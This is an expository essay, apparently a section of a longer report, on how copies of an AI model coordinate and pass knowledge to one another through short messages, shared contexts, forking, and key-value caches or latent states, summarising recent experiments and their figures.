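In a more practical test, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can pick up experts' unstated know-how from their work (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*). They looked at how mathematics tutors respond to a child's mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They also had it write a guide without seeing any conversations.

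They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics either one of the guides or no guide. After exclusions, 456 people remained, each of whom had replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o graded how useful and how caring the replies were, each from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the novices fell short of the experts on average.

| Guide given to the novices | Points below the experts |
| :- | :- |
| None | 0.84 |
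| GPT-4o's, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, written from conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, written from conversations, any length | −0.09 |

The guide in the last row scored about half a point higher than the experts' own. Most of that gain was in how caring the replies were, and the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. The unrestricted guide included instructions for novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. In the experts' guide, encouragement was one of ten possible strategies, perhaps because good tutors do it without thinking. The grader was also a model, and it may give higher scores to replies that follow a model's advice.

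The second row matters most for copies. Without any conversations, GPT-4o wrote a guide about as good as the one from the interviews. Its weights already contained roughly what experts can say about their work, so any copy could have written something similar. The further improvement came from the 320 conversations in its context, so a copy that hadn't read them would have been back at 0.48.

So a model can learn unstated know-how without joining the experts' conversations, which counts against Collins and Thorne, but it needs a record of the experts at work. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to commonly move local know-how into databases and weights that people can copy at almost no cost. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who knows which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. A supermarket chain can now learn this too, because its tills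 record every sale. A new line of research has no comparable record for a model to learn from.

### Matching without a word

If copies find the same things important, they should be able to coordinate without communicating. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 13 models in about 53,000 games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026). They told each copy that the other players ran the same model, and each copy made one choice without seeing the others' choices. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

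In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the equilibrium in almost every game. Many smaller models did well when both players gained by choosing the same thing. When the players had to choose different things, several of these models scored below −0.5, because identical reasoning led both copies to the same choice. The two frontier models did much better in those games.

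Copies did poorly in games between two teams, with four to six copies in all. Once each copy had three options, nearly every model scored below the equilibrium in most types of game. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of these games because of cost, and the largest model they included has 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a large team of current models would do.

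They also tested only copies, so their results don't show whether a copy is a better partner than another model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this. More than 20 models answered a set of questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. A typical question lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and a player wins by choosing the same place as an unseen partner. The score is the probability that two players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Qwen models paired with one another scored 1.92, and Llama models paired with one another scored 2.24.

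Groups of models from a single family matched more often than mixed groups. These families consisted of successive versions of a model, and identical copies would presumably match at least as well. Models and people often failed to match each other. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed that a partner would say 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

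But a copy isn't always a better partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models always cooperated, both with their own copies and with other large models. Cooperation broke down only when one player was a small model that tended to betray. The outcome of this game depended on the partner's tendency to cooperate, which models with different weights can share.

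Models also don't always use what they could work out about a partner. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that significantly improved coordination by prompting the model to predict the other player's move before making its own.

### Same reasoning, different evidence

These games leave out the main difficulty of working together, because both players start with the same information. Aharon and colleagues introduced a small difference by shuffling the order of the options. When they let the model GPT-oss-120B reason for longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. That strategy would work perfectly if both copies had the same list, but with shuffled lists, two copies could each correctly predict that the other would take the first option and still give different answers.

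In a matching game, the copies' contexts are nearly the same, so they can match their answers mostly by relying on their shared weights. In a research project the contexts soon differ, which is why copy B could not work out what copy A had found during their day on the faulty speech-recognition system. Better reasoning about A wouldn't have helped, because B lacked an observation that A had made. Once A mentions the odd machine, though, B will probably suspect the hardware too, without further explanation.

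### Why new projects gain the least

Collins and Thorne describe scientific knowledge as starting in conversation among a few people and gradually reaching print. Knowledge of the TEA laser spread this way. Newcomers who had seen a working laser could copy the frame that held its capacitor without knowing anything about inductance. The reason the frame mattered became widely understood and appeared in print only later.

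A model trained today has probably read that explanation, so any copy could avoid the mistake. A model trained on everything in print in early 1971 would probably have put the capacitor on the bench, and so would a thousand copies of it. More copies would not have helped until one of them tried putting it on the frame and told the others.

If small teams do have an advantage in tacit knowledge, it probably matters most at this stage. Lin and colleagues found that members of remote teams took less part in conceiving the research, which is some evidence for this. At this stage, team members share hunches, failed attempts and a feel for the equipment, all acquired in the past few weeks. The weights contain none of this because they are older than the project. By the time the findings are published and a new model has learned from them, other groups can read them too, so knowing them is no longer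 much of an advantage.

How much local knowledge copies need, beyond what the shared weights give them, depends on the work. Some mathematical problems require almost none because their statements contain everything relevant, so a large group of copies can start with most of what it needs. Work on a new instrument requires more, because its faults aren't in the training data. The first copy to discover a fault is the only one that knows about it until it tells the others.

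## What is lost when one instance tells another what it has learned?

An instance usually shares what it has learned by writing a text message much shorter than its context. The software adds the message to another instance's context, and that instance reads it with the same weights but can't see the rest of the sender's context. An instance that reports on 200,000 tokens of work in a 400-token message leaves out 99.8% of the text. Omitting most of this text does no harm, because it is routine program output and abandoned drafts, but the sender has to choose what to include before anyone knows what the receiver will need.

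### A failed experiment and its summary

Copies A and B were investigating why a speech-recognition system's training breaks down, and by the first evening A suspected that one machine rounds numbers differently from the rest. Suppose A tests this the next morning by moving the training run to another machine, and training breaks down again. A tells B that the run failed after 50 minutes on a different machine, so the hardware isn't the cause. B stops thinking about hardware and spends the day on the data.

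The machine A had asked for was busy, so the program that assigns jobs to machines ran the job on the suspect machine instead, and the experiment never tested A's idea. The program recorded this in A's log, but A overlooked the entry among thousands of routine ones, so A's report doesn't mention it.

B could still have caught the mistake. It had read A's earlier notes, which gave the usual time to breakdown as three hours on most machines and under an hour on the suspect one. B also knew that this failure came after 50 minutes, which should have made it wonder which machine had done the work, but it didn't connect the two facts.

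The report also omits the fact that the log files record times in the wrong time zone. A discovered this on the first day and has allowed for it ever since, so the correction now seems too obvious to mention. If B compares A's breakdown times with the times of its own data backups, it will find no match even if the backups are to blame.

A message can therefore fail in three ways:

- The sender doesn't know what the receiver lacks, as with the time zone.
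- The sender never noticed that something mattered, as with the log entry.
- The receiver has the fact but doesn't use it, as with the 50 minutes.

### When is a short message enough?

A message can be very short and still lose nothing that matters. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, define the loss with a quantity from information theory called mutual information. Written I, it measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If M is the sender's full context, m the message, Y what the receiver has to work out, and X the receiver's own task, the loss is

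Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

Suppose B has to decide which of four machines to take out of service, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Identifying it takes two bits. If A's context identifies the machine but A tells B only that it is one of the two older ones, the message carries one of the two bits, so Δ is one bit. If A names the machine, Δ is zero, however much else A leaves out. Δ can't be negative, because A writes the message from its context and can't add information the context lacks.

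Leaving things out also has a benefit, since the receiver has less clutter to read. Yu and colleagues combine the two effects in one equation:

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ

H(M | m) is the amount of information in the sender's context that the message leaves out, so the receiver doesn't have to process it. The weight β is larger for stronger models because they handle clutter better, so they gain less from a shorter text and lose more from an omission.

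They tested this in 18 comparisons across five sets of tasks, using three models of different strength. Each time, the model worked through the same subtasks either in one continuous context or in separate contexts linked by short messages. Separate contexts helped when the messages contained nearly everything the next instance needed, and they helped weaker models most. When the messages left out something necessary, the benefit shrank or became a loss, especially for stronger models. The equation explains the direction of these results better than their size, because β is interpreted as a model's ability and has no independent scale. Still, it suggests that a summary format suited to one model may limit its successor.

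A message can also be enough for the next instance but not for the one after that. An instance needs only the name of the faulty machine to take it out of service, but a later instance that has to explain the fault also needs the evidence. *AgentCollabBench*, a set of 900 tasks for testing teams of agents, covers a related danger, in which an agent in a chain silently drops a constraint but the final output still looks correct. Checking only the output won't reveal the loss.

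### How much do teams of copies lose?

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurements in *TeamGym*. They built team problems from contracts, regulations, company reports, medical records and program code. For each problem, they looked for a smallest set of decisive facts, such that a model can justify the right answer only if it has all of them.

One problem is to calculate how many digital customers the American health company CVS had per billion dollars of revenue in each of its three divisions, and to find the division with the highest ratio. The answer depends on four facts: the 47 million digital customers, and the divisions' revenues of $91.4 billion, $169.2 billion and $106.6 billion. The ratios are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per billion dollars, so the first division has the highest. If four participants each hold one of these facts, none of them can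 calculate any of the ratios alone.

Park and colleagues gave each problem to the same model under three conditions:

1. One instance receives all the decisive facts.
2. A team receives the same facts, one per participant. A coordinator questions one participant at a time, collects 15 replies and then decides.
3. The same team receives documents that contain the facts, and each participant has to find its own.

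The *communication gap* is the drop in success from the first condition to the second, and the *retrieval gap* is the further drop from the second to the third. The model, the problem and the facts stay the same, so differences in what the participants learned in training can't explain either gap.

Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the communication gap averaged 22.9 percentage points and the retrieval gap another 19.9. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, lost much less than average on some kinds of problem and much more on others. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved in five of the collections.

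| Problems | One instance, all the facts | Team, one fact each | Team, facts in documents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Commercial contracts | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Company reports | 100.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Banking regulations | 100.0 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions about code | 84.4 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| Repairs to code | 72.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 |

A contract problem has only two decisive facts, each about 116 tokens long, so a participant can quote its own. In the code repairs, a single piece of evidence averages about 3,600 tokens, so a participant probably has to summarize it. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence for questions about code is as short as in the contracts. But those questions need about seven pieces each, and losing any one of them can make the team fail. Research on a faulty training run looks more like the code problems than the contracts.

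These figures have some weaknesses. There were only 12 code repairs, and Park and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once with all the facts, which favours that model in the first column. Some of the average gap also comes from replies in a format the software couldn't read. This happened in 9.4% of the legal runs with one fact per participant, mostly with replies from Claude models. Counting only runs that produced a valid answer reduces the communication gap for legal problems from 25.5 points to 20.5.

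The retrieval gap also affects instances working alone, because finding a decisive fact in a long text is hard for any instance. When one GPT-5.5 instance received all the documents for the company-report problems, it solved 73.3%, fewer than the team that had divided the documents. In 18 of 60 such runs on financial problems it returned no usable output, which accounts for some of the failures.

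Longer messages help up to a point. On 53 legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens lifted GPT-5.5's success from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Almost no messages reached the 256-token limit, so the remaining failures had other causes.

### Facts that only one member holds

Psychologists have also studied this problem in human groups. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden profile*, a group decision in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, but the facts that single members hold would reveal the right one if combined. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that the members have to exchange facts, because a majority vote or an average of opinions isn't enough. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spend much more of their discussion on what everybody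 already knows than on what only single members know, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests teams of copies on such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has stopped the truck. North Hill is the right choice because it can still be reached by a driveway, but each agent's own information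 makes another destination look better.

On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, compared with 73.3% when every agent had all the facts. On the full set of 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. The best team, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

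To find out where the facts were lost, Li and colleagues forced every agent in 18 of the tasks to state all its information in the first round. Success rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them. Only instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked less well, giving 46.7% success on the three original tasks. A simple procedure raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% on the 18 tasks without telling the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the favourite option might be wrong, and then each summed up the evidence and voted.

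An agent can easily share everything it knows when that is a handful of sentences, but a research instance may have hundreds of thousands of tokens to share. In other respects the test was harder than ordinary teamwork, because the agents had no warning that their information differed, whereas copies that divide up a project can expect it to. The models also date from 2025, and GPT-5.5's small losses on contracts and company reports suggest that a newer model does much better when a coordinator asks for the facts.

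A coordinator can only ask about information it expects a participant to have. Park and colleagues tested two older Qwen3 models on 59 financial problems, in a version where one participant held nearly all the decisive facts. The team solved 37.3% of the problems when the coordinator asked specific questions, and 64.1% when the researchers replaced each question with a neutral invitation to contribute. In one case, the coordinator asked a participant how a company recorded its fees. The participant also held facts about an acquisition, taxes and pay, but in three attempts it passed on only two of its five facts, and the team failed each time. When the participant was given a list of the topics its facts covered, it passed on all five, and the team succeeded every time.

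The physicists Collins studied had the same difficulty, which he called mismatched salience. Copies start out with the same sense of what is important, but these teams still had it because the coordinator couldn't see what the participant had read.

### Facts that arrive and go unused

Putting a fact in the receiver's context doesn't guarantee that the receiver will use it. Park and colleagues tested this with 44 tax problems in which two participants held all the decisive facts and the others held none. When the others had no documents to read, the final decision was right 69.9% of the time. When the others had documents, they wrote nearly four times as much, and success fell to 21.2%, even though the two informed participants had the same facts as before. Deleting the extra messages just before the final decision brought success back to 68.9%. Success dropped with GPT-5.5 as well as with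 the two Qwen3 models. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distracting or contradictory claims.

*SILO-BENCH* (2026), which divides computing tasks among agents, reports a similar pattern: agents communicate actively but fail to turn the exchange into correct results.

If long messages can bury the evidence, it might be better to send only a judgement and a number for how sure the sender is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) explains why the number matters. Suppose one agent's evidence makes "yes" 70% likely, and a second agent's evidence moves this to either 85% or 55%. If the second agent replies only "yes", the first can't tell which. If it replies "55%", the first can add another piece of its own evidence, which lowers the figure to 45% and changes the answer to "no". In the mathematical model behind this example,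 a pair that exchanges only "yes" or "no" settles on the less likely answer a quarter of the time.

Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents saw half the cells, and they took turns sending messages for four rounds before each move. Asking the models to state probabilities was mostly no better than asking them to name a move. So the researchers trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities, so that moves given a 70% probability would be right about 70% of the time. This correction at least doubled the success rate. They also tested two models with free-form messages, where each agent received the other's full response, and the success rate was close to zero. One of those models, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% of the mazes when it could see the whole maze.

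Corrected probabilities therefore beat free text in this task, but the correction relied on known answers from similar mazes, and a new research project has no comparable answers. Some of the gain was also easy to get, because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overruled most other moves worked about as well as the trained correction. Even with the correction, the language models did far worse than small models trained specifically on such mazes.

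Including the sender's reasoning can still help. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, removed different kinds of content from messages between agents based on two Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell significantly when the messages lacked reasoning or checks, and putting critical information back fixed up to 86.2% of failed cases. This result probably differs from the maze result because these agents all worked from the same question, so a reader could check each step of an argument. In the maze, an agent's argument is partly about cells that the reader can't see. When A tells B that the hardware isn't at fault, it would help to add the name of the machine that ran the job, which B could check against the log.

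### Evidence that means nothing on its own

Evidence is hardest to pass on when the sender cannot recognize its importance. Copy A has a list of times when training broke down, and copy B has a list of times when the data backups ran. Neither list alone points to a cause, but together they might show that every breakdown follows a backup. If each copy reports only what it considers relevant to the fault, both may leave out their lists.

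*The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (Salahshour, 2026) gives an exact version of this problem. Two senders see the same clue, which is usually right but sometimes wrong, and each also sees the result of a private coin toss. The setup can link the tosses to the clue so that they match when the clue is right and differ when it is wrong. Comparing the two tosses then reveals every error. But each toss alone is still fifty-fifty and gives no information about the answer. A sender's best estimate is the same whichever way its coin fell, so reporting that estimate can't help the receiver, however precise it is. The senders have to pass on the raw tosses or something computed from them.

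This limits the approach that worked in the mazes. A calibrated probability summarizes very well what the sender's evidence implies by itself, but it leaves out evidence that matters only in combination with someone else's. Salahshour also found this in a text task where each sender read a description of one bit and the receiver had to decide whether the two bits agreed. The receiver performed near chance when messages were based on each sender's own predictions, but almost perfectly when they used the language model's internal state, a method described in the next section.

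### What identical weights can't restore

The participants in Park and colleagues' teams had identical weights, which is as alike as training can make them, and the communication gap still remained. Copies can save words on anything they both learned in training. A doesn't have to explain to B what a rounding error is, and it can skip a step of reasoning that B could work out from the facts, but it still has to report the facts.

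Two of the three failures therefore come directly from separate contexts, because A can't see what B lacks and B can't search A's context for something A overlooked. The third, unused facts, can also occur when a single instance has a cluttered context, and a better model overlooks fewer facts. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, the final decision-maker received some correct inferences along with the facts it already had. This raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model decided, but only by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did, presumably because GPT-5.5 had already drawn more of the inferences itself.

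Training can also improve how copies ask and report, and every copy then shares the improvement. When Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on contract problems and rewarded only the quality of the final answer, its score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. After training, its coordinator questioned every participant on all the validation problems, up from 80.6%. This habit carried over to merger agreements, which were not in the training data, but the score there barely rose, from 5.1% to 5.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

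A similar habit would have helped with the faulty machine. If training had taught the model to state where each job actually ran, A would have looked for the scheduler's entry and put it in the report. Without that habit, B could have learned of the entry only by reading the log.

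## Can an instance hand over its context or internal state directly?

Copy A's report on its failed training run left out a log entry that copy B needed. An operator could avoid such omissions by instead copying A's whole context, including the program output and everything A has written, into a new instance. The new instance has the same weights as A, so it computes the same internal state from the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences, and can continue where A stopped.

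People can't hand over their experience this way. If the Moscow physicist Checkhov had filmed every day he spent measuring sapphire, the Glasgow group would have needed years to watch the films, and their own training would have shaped what they noticed. A copy reads the record of A's day with the same weights A used that day. If A suspects one machine and would name it if asked, but has never written this down, the copy would very probably name it too. Instances can therefore pass on project knowledge that nobody has put into words by sharing the text that produced it.

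The log entry that A overlooked is now in the copy's context, but the copy is about as likely as A to overlook it. The copy needs a reason to look at the entry, such as a question about which machine ran the job.

### What the copy may lack

The handover still works with random sampling, because the tokens A has already drawn are now fixed text. Sampling only makes the two instances diverge afterwards. Rounding can do the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers from model services vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 identical requests at that setting and got 80 different answers, which first diverged around token 103. The hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on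 what else it is processing, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. Software that fixes the order removes the differences.

Deleted text leaves a bigger gap. Some software discards a model's reasoning once it has answered, and compaction replaces a long session with a summary. A copy of A's context then lacks the deleted text, but so does A. If the operator saved the full transcript, a new instance can read that instead and have more information than A does.

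### 33 gigabytes or 400 kilobytes

The operator can hand over either the text or the key-value cache that the model has computed from it. The cache is much larger. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, where every key and every value is a list of 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. For each token the cache needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore has a cache of about 33 gigabytes. Its text is about 400 kilobytes, roughly 80,000 times smaller.

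The extra data contains nothing new, because anyone with the weights and the text can recompute it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They removed the cache and recomputed everything for each new token, and each model produced exactly the same 30 tokens as it did with the cache. Thirty tokens is too short a test to rule out the rounding differences that Thinking Machines found, but a receiver would lose no knowledge because of them.

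An instance that receives the cache doesn't have to process the text itself. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 14 quadrillion operations to read 100,000 tokens. Sending the cache over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes under three seconds. Which method is faster depends on the hardware, but the receiver ends up in the same state either way.

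The cache for a passage also reflects the text before it, so it can preserve traces of that earlier text after someone deletes it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that belonged to the examples. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never read the examples and 63.4% when it kept them, so most of the benefit had passed into the question's cache. The cache can therefore add information to the text that remains after a deletion, though it adds nothing to the complete text. Normally the traces don't last, because software that deletes an early passage has to recompute the cache for everything after it.

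### Forking

*Forking* means starting several instances from an exact copy of one instance's context. After A's first day, the operator could fork A three times and have one fork test the suspect machine, another look at the data and the third reread the code. All three would begin with everything A had learned, so nobody would have to write a briefing.

Forking also takes little extra memory or computation, because a model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Whatever a fork writes next leaves the keys and values of the earlier tokens unchanged, so all the forks can use one stored cache for the part they share. *DARIC* (2026) describes how serving software compares each new request with earlier ones, finds the longest identical beginning and reuses the cache for that stretch. Ten forks of a 100,000-token context can share one 33-gigabyte cache on the same machine,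 whereas ten separate caches would take 330 gigabytes.

But each fork starts with part of its window already full, and with any mistakes A has made. If A had wrongly ruled out the hardware before the operator forked it, every fork would start by looking elsewhere. By the second evening, each fork has also learned things that the others haven't, so they are in the same position as A and B were after their first day.

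### Why merging is harder

Merging the forks back into one instance that has all their experience would be useful, but nobody has a clean way to do it.

The obvious method is to paste the contexts one after another. Suppose the forks share 200,000 tokens from the first day and each adds 300,000 on the second. A window of a million tokens can hold the shared part and two of the branches, which total 800,000 tokens, but not a third, which would bring the total to 1.1 million. Even when everything fits, a model uses a long context unevenly and misses more of it as it grows.

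The joined text is also odd to read, because one fork's second day follows another's, though neither fork knew what the other was doing. If the first fork changed a setting and the second fork assumed the old value throughout, the merged instance has to work out that the second wasn't correcting the first.

Joining the caches instead of the texts would save the merged instance from reading everything again, but the result differs from the cache the model would compute from the joined text. *A³* (2025) identifies two faults. The easier one to fix is that each cache numbers its tokens as if the other did not exist. Software can renumber them, as *Agent Primitives* (2026) does when joining caches from agents that run the same model.

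The harder problem is that the model processed the second text without the first in its context. Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it. Suppose one cache comes from a list of breakdown times and the other from a list of backup times. If the model had read the lists together, it could have linked a backup at 2:05 to a breakdown at 2:10 as it read the backup. In the joined caches, no such link exists until a later token attends to both lists. *CacheWeave* (2026) reports a substantial loss of accuracy on tasks that require reasoning across separately processed texts, and *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) finds that the loss remains substantial after the positions are corrected.

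Engineers can fix the problem by recomputing the cache for selected tokens, such as those that would change most or those that matter most to the question. They can also train the model to work with separate caches, though *DARIC* points out that such training is expensive.

The most encouraging result on merging comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. Two agents each processed one of the documents needed to answer a question, before anyone had asked it. A third agent, based on a smaller model, received both caches through a trained converter and then the question. It gave exactly the right answer to 56.0% of 7,241 questions. The same model answered 23.8% correctly when it received the two agents' documents as text, and 35.9% when it read all the documents itself.

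The text versions contained the same documents in full, so the cache's better result can't be due to extra information. The converter had trained on about 20,000 questions of this type, while the text versions had no such training. Part of the gain may come from the trained system learning to give short answers in the expected form, which matters a great deal when only an exact match counts. Still, the experiment shows that a trained converter can make two separately computed caches usable together, at least for short documents.

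### Passing internal state between copies

Researchers have tried using several kinds of internal state as messages. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists averaged token representations, the activations at one or more positions, and key-value caches. Caches have become the most popular, and copies of one model can exchange them without conversion.

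Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further and removed the text between agents. Normally a model turns the output of its last layer into a token and reads that token back in. Their agents fed the output back in directly, for up to 80 steps, and then passed the whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent wrote anything. Across nine sets of questions, accuracy averaged 2.8% higher than with written messages for agents working in a chain, and 4.6% higher for specialists reporting to a summarizer. The method was also about four times as fast.

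These steps never become text, so the receiver gets something it could not have read. Zou and colleagues calculate that a single step in Qwen3-8B could in theory carry as much information as 377 tokens of text, but the modest gains suggest that the agents used little of this capacity.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the cache's content by giving it the cache from a different question. They did this in two situations. In one, only the sender had seen a short list of invented names and words, and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. In the other, both agents had an ordinary exam question that the receiver could answer alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B.

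| Cache the receiver was given | Invented facts only the sender had seen | Medical exam questions both had |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The right one | 100.0 | 75.2 |
| One from another question | 11.1 | 74.8 |
| All zeros | 1.8 | 60.5 |

In the first situation, the cache clearly delivered the facts. With the wrong cache, the receiver did worse than guessing because it often answered from the other question's list. In the second situation, the right cache was hardly better than the wrong one. The same was true across nine combinations of model and test, where the right cache changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.5 points. An agent does gain from receiving a normal cache instead of zeros, but on questions like these it gains almost nothing from what the sender worked out about the particular question. The improvement Zou and colleagues measured probably has another cause.

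Even where the cache was essential, plain text worked at least as well. When Cheng and colleagues pasted the invented facts into the receiver's prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 100%, as it had with the cache. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 85% with the cache and nearly 100% with the text. They included the text only to check that the task was solvable, but the result is what we would expect if a cache is a precomputed reading of a text.

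Sending a cache does work better than sending text when the text is only a summary. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) gave one model a set of documents and another model a question about them. For one pair of 3-billion-parameter models, both fine-tuned from the same original, the receiver scored 0.23 out of 1 with no help and 0.43 after an exchange of written messages. It scored 0.65 with the sender's cache from 70% of the layers, and 0.73 when it read the documents itself. The paper reports similar results for identical copies. The sender wasn't given the question, so it had no basis for selecting what to put in a message, and sending the cache made that selection unnecessary. Replacing the receiver's activations at its last token with the sender's scored only 0.05, because this overwrote the information the receiver had computed about the question.

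Sending only part of the cache saves space, but it works less well when the receiver depends more on the cache. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B pass its cache to a copy of itself and deleted more and more of it. When the copy could also see the question, keeping 10 of the 288 parts gave 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics, against 91.7% with the full cache. When it couldn't see the question, the full cache gave 88.0%, but accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of KVComm that sends about 30% of the layers. It scored about 32% on the invented facts, compared with 100% for the full cache.

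### Passing internal state between different models

Different models encode the same text as different numbers, so one model can't use another's cache without a trained converter. Fu and colleagues built a converter that blends the sender's cache into the receiver's while both models process the same question. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, accuracy averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with written messages, depending on the sender. The exchange also took less time because the sender wrote no message.

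Most of this gain may not come from the sender's knowledge. Fu and colleagues trained a converter with Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver. Averaged over four sets of questions, the fine-tuned receiver scored 41.5% alone, 46.4% with a copy of itself as sender, and 48.0% with a different model. About three quarters of the improvement therefore occurred even when the sender had no new knowledge to add. Cheng and colleagues tested one of the released converters on their invented facts, and the receiver did no better with the right cache than with the wrong one. The converter may help the receiver process a question it already has, but there was no sign that it delivered facts from the sender.

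Chen and colleagues trained their converter to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed itself, and the converted cache does deliver facts. They tested six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When both models saw the question, caches did better than written messages in all six pairings on the three kinds of question used in training. Written messages did better in all six pairings on general-knowledge questions, which were not used in training, and in five pairings on medical questions. The caches' advantage seems to depend partly on training for the task.

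When only the sender saw the question, sending the cache worked better than sending a message in 33 of 36 comparisons, often by a large margin. On science questions, the receiver got about 90% right with the cache and 19% to 24% with a message, no better than guessing among four options. The messages presumably left out the options. Copying the question into the message would have worked far better, since the receiver alone gets about 90% of these questions right when it sees them. The messages were 3 to 4 kilobytes, while the caches were 27 to 30 megabytes.

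A smaller message might be possible. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a converter to send a compressed summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments, it improved exact answers by 23% and was 8.5 times as fast as text. Most of this effort is unnecessary for copies of one model, because they can already read each other's caches. The strongest results also come from cases where the competing message was poor.

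### Why keep messages in words?

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company run by copies of an AI that send each other "lossless latent representations", with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Its author gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The transfer would be lossless, but a transcript is already lossless between exact copies, so sending the cache only saves the time the receiver would take to read the transcript. Copies could still miscommunicate, because a receiver can have a fact in its context and not use it.

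Lossless exchange also doesn't scale. If 30 instances each produce 300,000 tokens in a day, together they produce nine million, enough to fill nine million-token context windows. No instance can take in all of it, so someone has to choose what to share, whether as text or as internal state.

A footnote to the same essay suggests that this limit may be useful, because having to put a finding into a few words makes the sender compress it "into actual insight". The author compares this to leaders who force people to keep things simple. Yu and colleagues' results with short messages give the idea some support. The footnote adds that the tokens needn't be ordinary language. A trained cache compressor could also learn to select what to pass on, but it would select for the tasks it was trained on, and a new project may need different information.

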